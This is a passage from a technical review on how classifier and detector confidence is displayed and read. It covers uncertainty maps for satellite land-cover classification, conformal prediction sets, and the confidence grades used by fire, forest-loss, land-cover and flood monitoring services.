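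Both observers judged 30 falsely marked places to be targets before they saw any marks, and only these first judgments show that those answers were not automation bias. But recording a first answer may make people reluctant to change it, as perhaps happened with the ordinary prompts in mammography. Experimenters can avoid this by separating the two readings by several weeks or by using different people for each. They also need some observers to judge the same places twice without marks, because people change some answers anyway.

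The share of correct marks in the test affects what the counts mean. If 95 of every 100 marks were correct, the reflexive observer's habit would produce about 19 changes for the better and 2 for the worse, so accepting most marks would be sensible. A fairer measure compares the observer's shift in criterion with the ideal shift. Bartlett and McCarley's participants shifted their criterion about half as far as was ideal, so on average they relied on the cue too little, though some individuals may have always deferred to it.

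Two further checks can identify people who accept marks without judging the image. The first is to record whether they looked at it. Du and colleagues counted an alarm as followed blindly if the participant reported a threat without opening the photographs, and an eye tracker can similarly show whether an observer looked at a marked place. The second is to compare responses to marks on clear and unclear objects. Observers who weigh a mark against the image should reject it more often on an obvious shed than on a blurred one, so accepting both equally often suggests that they are not judging the image.

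Separate counts can also explain why a display had no overall effect. The confidence labels in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* brought no overall improvement, but when the adviser was "somewhat" rather than "highly" confident, participants rejected more of its wrong advice and more of its correct advice. Unlike the participants who ignored "Orange 2.14", they used the confidence information, but it changed how readily they agreed without making them better at picking out errors.

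## Showing classifier uncertainty on satellite maps

Software that classifies a satellite image gives every pixel a class, such as grass or water, and paints it in that class's colour, whereas a detector leaves most of a photograph unmarked. For example, van der Wel, van der Gaag and Gorte, in *Visual Exploration of Uncertainty in Remote-sensing Classification*, mapped the Westland, a greenhouse district in the Netherlands, from a Landsat satellite image. Their classes were water, grass, arable land, forest, bare soil and built-up area, which they split into urban, industrial and greenhouse land.

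Most probabilistic classifiers calculate a probability for every class at every pixel, but an ordinary map shows only the most likely class. A pixel that is 95% likely to be grass looks the same as one that is 40% likely. An accuracy figure for the whole map doesn't show where the errors are.

### Three measures for one pixel

Suppose a classifier with four classes gives Pixel A a probability of 0.55 for grass, 0.40 for arable land, 0.05 for forest and 0 for water. The top probability is 0.55. The margin is the gap between the two most likely classes, here 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. The entropy uses all the probabilities:

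entropy = −Σ p × log₂(p), summed over all classes

Pixel A has an entropy of 1.22 bits, of which grass contributes 0.47, arable land 0.53 and forest 0.22. Entropy is 0 if one class has a probability of 1. With four classes, its maximum is 2 bits, when all four are equally likely.

Pixel B is also most likely grass, but its other probabilities are more evenly spread:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Which looks more certain |
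|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.55 | 0.50 | |
| Arable land | 0.40 | 0.17 | |
| Forest | 0.05 | 0.17 | |
| Water | 0 | 0.16 | |
| Top probability | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Margin | 0.15 | 0.33 | B |
| Entropy | 1.22 bits | 1.79 bits | A |

The margin is small for Pixel A because arable land is almost as probable as grass. The entropy is higher for Pixel B because all four classes have an appreciable probability. A map of margins and a map of entropy would therefore show an analyst different places as the most doubtful.

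In the Westland, the entropy map clearly separated farmland from built-up areas, but the maps of top probability and margin did not. Entropy was low in pastures and high in towns and along the boundaries between uniform areas.

### Changing the colours of the class map

Much of the evidence on how people read such maps comes from the 44 user studies reviewed in *How to Assess Visual Communication of Uncertainty?* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and Schiewe, 2014). Participants typically looked up a value with a legend, compared the uncertainty of two areas, or searched for the most uncertain place. The median number of participants was 31 in laboratory studies and 82 in web studies, and most studies recruited students.

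One way to show uncertainty is to fade the class colour towards white. In *Maps are not what they seem*, Hengl and Toomanian (2006) faded colours towards white where the prediction error was large on maps of soil properties in central Iran. They also tried mixing white pixels with the coloured ones. Fading works for class probabilities too, if the software blends the class colour with white as a heat map blends its colour with the picture.

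Mixing a dark forest green (red 0.1, green 0.5, blue 0.1) with an equal amount of white gives a pale green (0.55, 0.75, 0.55). If the map uses a similar pale green for grass, forest classified with low confidence will look like grass classified with high confidence. Snow and cloud cause the same confusion if the map shows them in white.

The few tests of whitening are not encouraging. In one study, ten people read uncertainty values less successfully from a whitened map than from two maps side by side. In another, the legend was too complex to read when both the data and the whitening varied continuously.

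Transparency looks similar to whitening but has an advantage when the class map is laid over the original satellite image. The map becomes more transparent as confidence falls, so the analyst can see the image where the labels are least trustworthy. In a test on land cover maps, transparency was more effective than saturation.

In *Visualizing Uncertain Information*, MacEachren (1992) suggested showing uncertainty through colour saturation, so that uncertain areas turn greyish but keep their hue. Kneusel and Mozer also associate the technique with *Visualizing geospatial information uncertainty* (MacEachren, Robinson and colleagues, 2005). Greyish colours are hard to tell apart, so readers may be unable to make out either the class or the confidence. One study in the review by Kinkeldey and colleagues encouraged the use of saturation, but several others found it less effective than the alternatives.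 The reviewers conclude that it cannot be recommended and prefer hue, lightness or transparency. Participants in one study liked saturation even though they did poorly with it.

Kneusel and Mozer also varied the saturation of the red shading in their satellite searches, and the shading helped people find restaurants. But it used a single hue on a grey photograph, so viewers could not confuse one class with another.

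A designer who uses lightness to show uncertainty has to choose whether light or dark means "uncertain". Most people expect light colours to mean uncertain, and in one test they also answered faster when they did. But in Leitner and Buttenfield's study, which compared lightness, saturation and texture, answers were most accurate when darker colours meant more uncertainty. Perhaps dark areas stand out more, which would help people looking for doubtful places and distract everyone else.

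In experiments with uncertain lines on a map, participants could tell apart up to four levels of grey or blur but only three kinds of dashing. A legend with ten shades of confidence would therefore show finer differences than people can distinguish.

### A confidence map beside or behind the class map

The designer can leave the class colours unchanged and show the classifier's confidence in a second map. Van der Wel and colleagues describe a grey-scale version that runs from black, where the most likely class has a low probability, to white, where it has a high one. The reader can view the two maps side by side or alternate between them in the same place. With alternation, the bright class colours leave an after-image on the grey map.

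They also propose a clickable map. Clicking Pixel A could show all four probabilities, or change its colour from grass to arable land, its second most likely class. Like the on-request marks in mammography, this keeps the display clear but shows no uncertainty for pixels the analyst doesn't click.

Another of their designs uses a threshold that the user chooses. At a threshold of 0.50, pixels above it are red and the rest are blue, and the saturation increases with distance from the threshold. Pixels A and B fall on opposite sides, but both are so close to 0.50 that they look nearly grey, whereas a binary mark would make them look completely different.

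Side-by-side maps did well when people only had to look up values. In one study, people read uncertainty more accurately from them than from a combined map, and in another their answers were slightly more accurate but slower. In a harder ranking task, people were less accurate with separate maps, perhaps because they had to look back and forth. One study found that alternating between maps did not differ significantly from static maps, and another found that it made people less accurate than static maps side by side. Kinkeldey and colleagues generally favour a combined map but see separate maps as a reasonable choice when the combined one becomes cluttered.

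### Animation

An animated map can show uncertainty by choosing each pixel's class at random in each frame, according to the pixel's class probabilities. Pixel A would be grass in about 55 of 100 frames, arable land in 40 and forest in 5. Areas where the class is nearly certain stay the same, while doubtful areas flicker. Kneusel and Mozer credit this method to Bastin, Fisher and Wood, who built a toolkit of linked, interactive views of image uncertainty (*Visualizing uncertainty in multi-spectral remotely sensed imagery*, 2002).

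Choosing each pixel's class independently at random can give a misleading picture of larger areas. Suppose a field covers 100 pixels, each with the same probabilities as Pixel A. About 19 frames in 20 will show between 45 and 65 pixels of grass. If the field holds a single crop, the true number is either 0 or 100, which the animation will practically never show. The number of grass pixels looks fairly certain, although the classification of the entire field is uncertain. Making neighbouring pixels change together would be more faithful, but it requires information about how errors are related across the image, which the separate pixel probabilities don't include.

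*Evaluating the perception of uncertainty in alternative visualization strategies* (2000) tested animation on classified satellite images with experts and relative novices. Both groups were highly successful at judging the uncertainty of pixels from grey-scale images and histograms, and moderately successful with random animation. Participants thought the animation gave a good impression of overall uncertainty but grey-scale images were better for specific information. They answered specific questions much more accurately with linked views and additional graphics. In most of the studies in the 2014 review, animation was no better than a still map.

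### Patterns and merged classes

A pattern drawn over the class colours shows uncertainty without altering them much. Several studies found that texture worked well, and in one, people performed about as well with a texture overlay as with separate maps. Kinkeldey and others also tested "noise annotation lines", a grid whose lines become noisier where the classification is less certain. Participants compared the uncertainty of areas on land cover maps, and the researchers recommend the grid for up to six levels of uncertainty. Patterns are hard to see in small areas, so they suit fields and forests better than a shed a few pixels wide.

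Two-way colour scales, which give each combination of class and confidence its own colour, quickly become unreadable. One early study used 15 data values and 15 levels of uncertainty, or 225 colours, and participants' judgments were not very accurate.

A scale that merges classes when confidence is low needs fewer colours. The software could show the narrowest group of classes with a combined probability of at least 0.80. Pixel A would be "farmland", because grass and arable land together reach 0.95. For Pixel B they reach only 0.67, so the software would add forest and show "vegetation" at 0.84. These labels are less specific but more likely to be correct. The drawback is that somebody has to choose the groups beforehand, and they may not suit every use. "Farmland" works for estimating how much land is in agricultural use but not for telling pasture from crops.

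### Reading uncertainty and deciding with it

Nearly all of the results above concern whether people could read the uncertainty. Kinkeldey and colleagues deliberately left decisions out of their 2014 review. *Evaluating the effect of visually represented geodata uncertainty on decision-making* (Kinkeldey, MacEachren and colleagues, 2017) covers decisions separately, because someone can read a value correctly and still use it badly.

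Suppose an inspector is looking for protected grassland that farmers have illegally ploughed. A visit costs 3 units and missing a ploughed field costs 10, so a visit is worthwhile if the probability of arable land is above 0.30. That probability is 0.40 for Pixel A and 0.17 for Pixel B, so only Pixel A is worth visiting. The class map shows both as grass. An inspector who reads the entropy map correctly and goes to the most uncertain place will visit Pixel B, which has the higher entropy.

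This inspector needs only a map of the probability of arable land, which is a score map with "arable" as the target. Van der Wel and colleagues mention such single-class maps but consider the information in them rather limited. That is probably true for exploring a whole landscape.

Asking users which map they prefer doesn't reliably show which one helps them make better decisions. In a web survey about soil maps, 263 end users received a decision task and chose from each pair the map they thought would support it better. The 2014 review found, as Tang and colleagues did with radiologists, that such preferences often did not match performance. A test of decisions would give people the same classifier with and without its uncertainty shown and compare the consequences of their choices. Kneusel and Mozer's search experiments measured outcomes, but their participants were looking for one restaurant,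 which is a different task from judging land cover.

### What the probabilities leave out

Even a readable map shows only the uncertainty that the classifier calculated. The classifier's probabilities add up to 1 across the classes it knows, so it has to assign every pixel to one of them. If it has no class for solar farms, it might label one in the Westland a greenhouse with a probability of 0.95. The entropy would be low, and the confidence map would show little uncertainty there. New terrain can therefore produce confident errors as well as doubtful pixels.

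*Visualising and tracking uncertainty in thematic classifications of satellite imagery* lists other sources of error. Sensors can be biased, so a classifier trained on one satellite's images may misread another's. A pixel can straddle a pond and a meadow, so a probability of 0.5 for each class may reflect a mixture rather than doubt. The image can also be slightly out of position. If a field of 10 by 10 pixels shifts sideways by one pixel, a tenth of its labels land on the neighbouring field, but the classifier's probabilities stay the same.

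MacEachren and colleagues (2005) classify uncertainty into nine types. The list given by UCGIS, a consortium of universities for geographic information science, includes completeness, lineage (how the data were produced), currency (how up to date they are) and credibility. A class probability covers little of what these types describe. For example, an image may be three years old, and the analyst can learn that only from a date.

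The uncertainty shown on a map can itself be wrong. The soil map SoilGrids 2.0 includes its own uncertainty estimates. *Interpreting and evaluating digital soil mapping prediction uncertainty* compared the map with independent data from the Netherlands and New Zealand and found that these estimates understated the uncertainty for sand and overstated it for clay in both countries.

Detectors score the boxes they propose but give no probability that the rest of the image is empty, a gap that classified maps do not have. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) tested whether calibration could supply that probability. For regions of one fixed size, Platt scaling reduced the calibration error from 0.99 to 0.002, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.54. When the researchers applied a correction to regions of another size, the error returned to about the uncalibrated level.

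An analyst can't work out how safe it is to skip an unmarked area from the detector's pixel scores alone, because the result depends on the image resolution. If each pixel has a 0.1% chance of belonging to a target, and the chances are independent, a region of 100 pixels has about a 90% chance of being empty. At ten times the linear resolution, the same region has 10,000 pixels, and with the same score per pixel its chance of being empty falls to about 0.005%, although nothing on the ground has changed.

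### Calibrated scores for very small targets

Calibration requires a rule for which detections count as correct. The usual rule is that a box must overlap the true object by some minimum, often an intersection over union of 0.5. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) argues that this rule fails for people who appear tiny in infrared drone images.

If a box is two pixels too far to the right and two too low, its overlap with a 60 by 60 pixel object is 0.88 and the detection counts as correct. The same error on a 6 by 6 pixel person gives an overlap of 0.29, so the detection counts as false, although it would lead an analyst to the right place. A detector trained on such labels learns to give low confidence to people it has found. If the display then fades low-confidence boxes, the boxes around these people almost disappear.

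*Correctness Metric Matters* replaces the overlap with a normalised Wasserstein distance, which treats each box as a bell-shaped blob and measures how far apart the blobs are. Small shifts then reduce the score gradually, even when the boxes barely touch. The paper builds this measure into training, even though Kuzucu and colleagues had shown that isotonic regression after training gave a calibration error more than 7 points lower than a detector with built-in calibration on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. It argues that a correction after training can rescale the scores but cannot repair a detector that has learned from wrong labels. This is a good argument for tiny targets, but it gives little reason to change the rule for aircraft or ships that fill hundreds of pixels.

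### Prediction sets

A detector can also answer with several classes, such as "truck or tractor", instead of one class and a score. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the true class with a stated probability, such as 90%. A simple version works like this:

1. The developer takes 99 labelled objects that the detector has not trained on and notes, for each one, 1 minus the probability that the detector gave to the true class.
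2. The developer sorts these numbers and takes the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.70.
3. For a new object, the software lists every class with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

Suppose a map labels each object with every class that has a probability of at least 0.30. An object with probabilities of 0.55 for truck, 0.40 for tractor and 0.05 for shed gets the label "truck or tractor". An object with 0.50 for truck and the rest spread thinly over many classes gets only "truck", so a short list does not always mean that the detector is sure. If no class reaches 0.30, the list is empty. According to *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026), a variant of conformal prediction called RAPS can prevent empty lists.

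The same paper stresses that the usual guarantee applies to all classes combined. Suppose 950 of 1,000 objects are tractors and 50 are missile launchers. The sets could reach 90% by containing the right class for 895 tractors and only 5 launchers, which would make the guarantee nearly useless to an analyst looking for launchers. Calibrating each class separately fixes this but needs enough labelled examples of each. With fewer than nine labelled launchers, the simple method can guarantee 90% only by adding "launcher" to every set.

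Conformal methods can also widen the boxes so that they contain the true outline with a stated probability. When the software predicts the class and the box together, the margin around the box has to be wide enough for every class in the set. An object labelled "truck or tractor" therefore gets a looser box than one labelled "truck", and the analyst has a larger area to examine where the detector is less sure.

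*Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies the approach to finding runways with a camera, where a statistical guarantee could help with safety. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested prediction sets on objects in satellite images, or tested whether analysts decide better when shown "truck or tractor" than when shown "truck, 55%".

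A set also exists only where the detector has proposed a box. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* shows cases in which the method fails because the detector made no prediction for an object. The method checks the class of the predicted box nearest to each true object, so it reveals little about false boxes, such as one drawn around a shed. If the detector draws 40 boxes and 30 of them surround sheds and hay bales, the sets can still contain the right class for nine in ten of the real vehicles. "90% coverage" on a satellite image therefore does not guarantee that nine in ten labels are correct, though a reader could easily take it that way.

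## Confidence grades in satellite products and military imagery tools

Working satellite services grade their detections with simpler methods than conformal prediction. Four public products, which cover fires, forest loss, land cover and floods, each give low confidence a different meaning:

| Product | What determines the grade | Kind of grade | How the map shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's active fires | Mainly heat and sun glint | Rank | Red pixels by default, with colour by confidence as an option |
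| Global Forest Watch's forest alerts | How many times, and by how many systems, a change was seen | Rank that can rise over time | Darker pixels for higher confidence |
| Dynamic World land cover | A neural network's score for each of nine classes | Scores that add up to 1 | Relief shading over the class colour |
| Copernicus floods | Three flood-mapping algorithms | Rough measure of trust | A layer separate from the flood map |

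### Fire pixels

NASA's Fire Information for Resource Management System (FIRMS) maps fires within about three hours of a satellite's pass. It uses two kinds of heat-sensing instrument, MODIS (pixels about 1 km wide) and VIIRS (about 375 m).

Schroeder, Giglio and Hall (2025), in *Collection 2 Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) 375-m Active Fire Product*, describe three classes for VIIRS:

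- Low confidence usually means a daytime pixel that sun glint may have affected, or one with a temperature anomaly below 15 K (15 °C).
- Nominal confidence means a pixel with no risk of glint and an anomaly above 15 K.
- High confidence means a pixel so hot that it saturated the sensor.

These classes are ranked but have no percentages attached. The top class depends more on heat than on certainty, so a small fire that is undoubtedly real stays at nominal unless it saturates the sensor.

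MODIS gives each fire detection a confidence figure from 0 to 100%, but the figure is not a probability. For a daytime fire on land, the algorithm calculates five scores between 0 and 1. Three measure how far the pixel stands out as hot, one falls as more neighbouring pixels are cloudy, and one falls as more of them are water. The confidence is the fifth root of their product.

If the three heat scores are 0.5 and there is no cloud or water nearby, the other two scores are 1 and the confidence is 66%. With two cloudy neighbouring pixels, the confidence drops to 57%, and with four it is 0% however hot the fire. At night the algorithm leaves out cloud and water, so the same three heat scores give 50%.

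A low grade doesn't mean that a fire is probably false. The algorithm's developers compared its detections with about 2,500 sharper satellite images and found that 1.2% of daytime fire pixels were false alarms. If a tenth of those pixels were graded low confidence and included every false alarm, 88% of the low-confidence fires would still be real. But the developers chose many of the images because they showed a lot of fire, and false alarms would make up a larger share where fires are rare.

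NASA (2026) leaves the choice of threshold to the user. It suggests that MODIS users who need few false alarms keep only nominal and high-confidence pixels, while those who must avoid missing fires keep all three classes. It also warns that the grade probably means different things in different parts of the world, and that nobody can set the best cutoff in advance.

The default FIRMS map doesn't show confidence grades. According to NASA's *How to Customize the Fires Displayed in FIRMS* (2022), fires are red unless the user changes the colour, and colouring them by confidence requires switching to an advanced mode. Casual visitors therefore mostly see only whether a fire was detected.

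### Why no night fire has low confidence

Dhage (2025), in *Systematic Absence of Low-Confidence Nighttime Fire Detections in VIIRS Active Fire Product*, counted the grades of 21.5 million VIIRS detections from one year. The percentages below follow from those counts:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.0% | 0% |
| Nominal | 77.2% | 98.9% |
| High | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| Detections | 15.5 million | 6.0 million |

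NASA's *VIIRS I-Band 375 m Active Fire Data* explains that low-confidence night pixels occur only in a region affected by the South Atlantic Magnetic Anomaly, which can disturb the sensor's readings, and that FIRMS removes them from its near-real-time data. The missing class is therefore documented, contrary to Dhage's account. Dhage also inferred that the algorithm discards night pixels below about 295 K, a limit that Schroeder and colleagues list among the detection tests.

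Dhage's practical concern still holds, because dropping all low-confidence pixels removes 16% of the daytime detections and none of the night ones, which raises the share of night fires from 27.9% to 31.5%. The "nominal" grade also seems to cover weaker evidence at night. Night detections can pass the tests with an anomaly below 15 K, yet outside the South Atlantic region none is graded low-confidence.

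Some false night detections must also carry a nominal or high grade, because there is no lower class for them. Schroeder and colleagues describe very large fires whose plumes of hot material the algorithm detected as fire on the ground, so some of the detected pixels fell outside the fire's real edge. The algorithm can't separate these plumes from surface fires at night.

Dhage's paper is only one case, but if someone who analysed millions of grades overlooked the published rule for them, a user with less time could easily do the same.

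### What a fire grade leaves out

A detection with a high confidence grade may not be a wildfire, because gas flares, cement works and volcanoes are hot too. FIRMS therefore has a separate layer for persistently hot places. The team built it from grid cells with at least five detections in a year, then used lists of industrial sites to leave out areas of burning vegetation. An analyst looking for new wildfires needs this layer as well as the confidence grade.

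The grades also don't cover places without a mark. Thick cloud usually prevents detection, so an empty part of the map may contain a fire that the satellite could not see. The detection algorithm identifies cloudy pixels, but FIRMS doesn't show them on its map. NASA tells users to check the satellite image from the same pass instead.

### One forest alert from first sign to confirmation

A fire pixel gets its grade from a single satellite pass, but a forest alert can gain confidence as more images arrive. Global Forest Watch, a monitoring service of the World Resources Institute (WRI), combines several alert systems in one layer. WRI's *Places to Watch* lists two that use optical satellites, one that uses radar, and DIST-ALERT, which covers all vegetation worldwide.

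An alert starts at low confidence. It rises to high confidence when one system has detected the change twice, and to highest when more than one system has detected it, according to a catalogue entry at Open Net Zero. Higher grades appear as darker pixels. The data file stores each pixel as one number. The first digit gives the grade (2 for low, 3 for high, 4 for highest), and the remaining digits give the number of days since 31 December 2014.

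Suppose loggers clear a plot of rainforest on 1 March 2026. The dates are invented but fit the satellites' schedules, and the date in the file is that of the first detection:

| Date | What happens | What the user sees | Number in the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Loggers clear the plot | No alert | None |
| 6 March | An optical system detects the change | Light pixel, low confidence | 24083 |
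| 11 March | Cloud hides the plot | Light pixel, low confidence | 24083 |
| 16 March | The same system detects the change again | Darker pixel, high confidence | 34083 |
| 18 March | The radar system detects it too | Darkest pixel, highest confidence | 44083 |

If the radar system had detected the clearing on 9 March, the alert would have gone directly from low to highest. In practice, a single system can take weeks or months to reach high confidence, according to Global Forest Watch. Its *GLAD Deforestation Alerts, Explained* puts the delay before one system's first detection at three days to several months, depending on cloud cover.

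DIST-ALERT gives a low-confidence alert after two or three unusual observations and a high-confidence one after four or more, according to Global Forest Watch's *Near-Real-Time Disturbance Alerts for All Vegetation Globally are Now Available on GFW*. With a clear view every three days, an alert would appear three days after the first unusual observation and reach high confidence six days after that.

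These grades give the number of detections, not a probability. A light pixel may be new, hidden by cloud or false, and its shade doesn't show which.

### Why agreement between systems is strong evidence

Global Forest Watch reports that combining the systems misses less forest loss but includes the false alarms from all of them. It also reports almost no false alarms among alerts that more than one system detected.

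A simple calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose 1,000 of a million pixels have lost their trees. Two systems each detect 80% of these and wrongly flag 0.1% of the rest, and their errors are independent:

| Alerts from | Real clearings | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one system | 960 | about 2,000 | 32% |
| Both systems | 640 | about 1 | 99.8% |
| Only one system | 320 | about 2,000 | 14% |

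Someone who acts only on the highest grade would have almost no false alerts but would miss a third of the clearings that the systems found. Real systems probably make some of the same errors, particularly the two optical ones, because haze can affect both in the same way. Agreement between an optical and a radar system should therefore be better evidence than agreement between the two optical systems, although both kinds of agreement get the same shade.

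Global Forest Watch's *Looking for the Quickest Signal of Deforestation* recommends using confidence grades to decide which alerts to follow up first. This does not mean discarding low-confidence alerts, which are often just the newest. In the simulated chemical plant, most people who had four alarm stages ignored nearly all the alerts in the lowest stage. A forest ranger who did the same would lose the time that early detection is meant to gain.

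Software that imports the alerts can also show an outdated grade or hide an alert. EarthRanger, a program for managing protected areas, imports the alerts and lets the user set a minimum confidence. According to EarthRanger's *Global Nature Watch (GNW)*, the import creates events but does not update them. An event created with low confidence on 6 March would therefore still have low confidence in EarthRanger on 18 March, when the original map shows the darkest shade.

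EarthRanger's import looks back at most 30 days. If the minimum confidence grade is set to "highest" and a second system takes 40 days to detect a clearing, the alert would apparently never reach the ranger. EarthRanger advises users in areas where this can happen to lower the minimum to "high". When a grade rises over time, setting a minimum can therefore delay an alert or keep it from arriving.

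### Dynamic World's relief shading

Dynamic World is a land-cover map that Google produces from Sentinel-2 satellite images. For each pixel, a neural network scores each of nine classes, such as water, trees, crops and built-up areas. Google states that the scores add up to 1. An uncertain pixel might have 0.49 for trees, 0.19 for snow and ice, and less than 0.08 for each of the other classes.

The scores add up to 1, but that doesn't make them calibrated, and Google puts the word "probabilities" in quotation marks. The network classifies each image separately and uses only a small area around each pixel. Google warns that the top score can therefore be fairly low for crops and other land covers that are partly defined by how they change over time. A user who removed every pixel with a top score below 0.60 might lose many correctly classified fields but hardly any lakes.

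The Dynamic World website colours each pixel by its most likely class and shows that class's score through hill-shading, the technique that makes mountains stand out on a relief map. The sample code in Google's *Dynamic World V1* does this in three steps:

1. It takes the highest of the nine scores and multiplies it by 100.
2. It treats the result as a height in metres and calculates how brightly light from one side would fall on that surface.
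3. It multiplies the class colour by this brightness.

The brightness therefore depends on how steeply the score changes from place to place, not on the score itself. A field that scores 0.95 throughout gets the same brightness as one that scores 0.45 throughout, because both are flat surfaces. At the default settings, with the light in the west and 45 degrees above the horizon, a score that rises by 0.20 over 20 metres towards the east gives full brightness, and one that falls at the same rate gives black.

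The display works well for finding places where the classifier's confidence is uneven, such as field edges and patchy vegetation, because these look rough. But an analyst who assumes that dark pixels are doubtful will often be wrong, and a large area of uniformly low confidence looks as smooth as one of high confidence. Fading the class colour according to the score itself would avoid these problems but would make some classes harder to recognise, as with the whitened maps.

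### Flood likelihood and places the radar cannot judge

The Global Flood Monitoring service of the European Union's Copernicus programme maps floods from Sentinel-1 satellite radar images. Three independently developed algorithms process each image, and the service combines their results into a flood map, which marks each cell as flooded or not, and a likelihood layer. The service's user manual, Copernicus Emergency Management Service's *Global Flood Monitoring (GFM)* (2025), describes ten layers, including these two.

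EODC, the data centre that runs the service, calls the likelihood values a "simplified appraisal of trust" in the combined method, which is a more modest claim than a probability of flooding. A single value also can't show whether the algorithms agree. If the service took a simple average, likelihoods of 90, 80 and 10 would give 60, and so would three uncertain results of 60. An analyst would want to check the first case against another source, because the results conflict and at least one of the algorithms must be badly wrong.

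Low likelihood is a reason for caution, but high likelihood doesn't rule out every problem. According to EODC's *GFM Product Output Layers*, the service also corrects for known lakes and rivers by changing cells that contain reference water from flooded to unflooded in both the flood map and the likelihood layer. A lake full of water can therefore appear unmarked. This makes sense for a flood map but could confuse someone looking for water in general.

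The service handles empty areas better than the fire map does. Radar often can't detect flooding in places such as cities, where missed floods are more likely than false detections. A separate layer marks such places as excluded if the algorithms found no flood there, but leaves detected floods visible. A user who displays this layer can distinguish areas where no flood was found from areas where radar can't reliably detect one. An analyst who opens only the flood map may assume that a blank city is dry.

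### Military displays

Published experiments include some military displays, such as the red ellipses that Setter and colleagues used and the threat bars and dots that Gardony and colleagues used. The researchers chose these displays for their experiments, so the studies don't establish how any tool in service draws detections or shows confidence. Marketing images are also weak evidence, because a vendor can choose both the scene and the scores. A manual or a detailed account by a user would be more informative, particularly if it explained whether marks carry a score and whether the analyst can change the threshold.

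The method used to confirm forest alerts would also be hard to apply to military vehicles. Cleared forest usually stays visibly cleared for months, so a second image can confirm the first. A truck can drive away between two passes, so its absence from the second image is poor evidence that the first detection was false. If grades rose only with repeated detections, parked vehicles would tend to get higher grades than moving ones, regardless of how clearly each had appeared in a single image.
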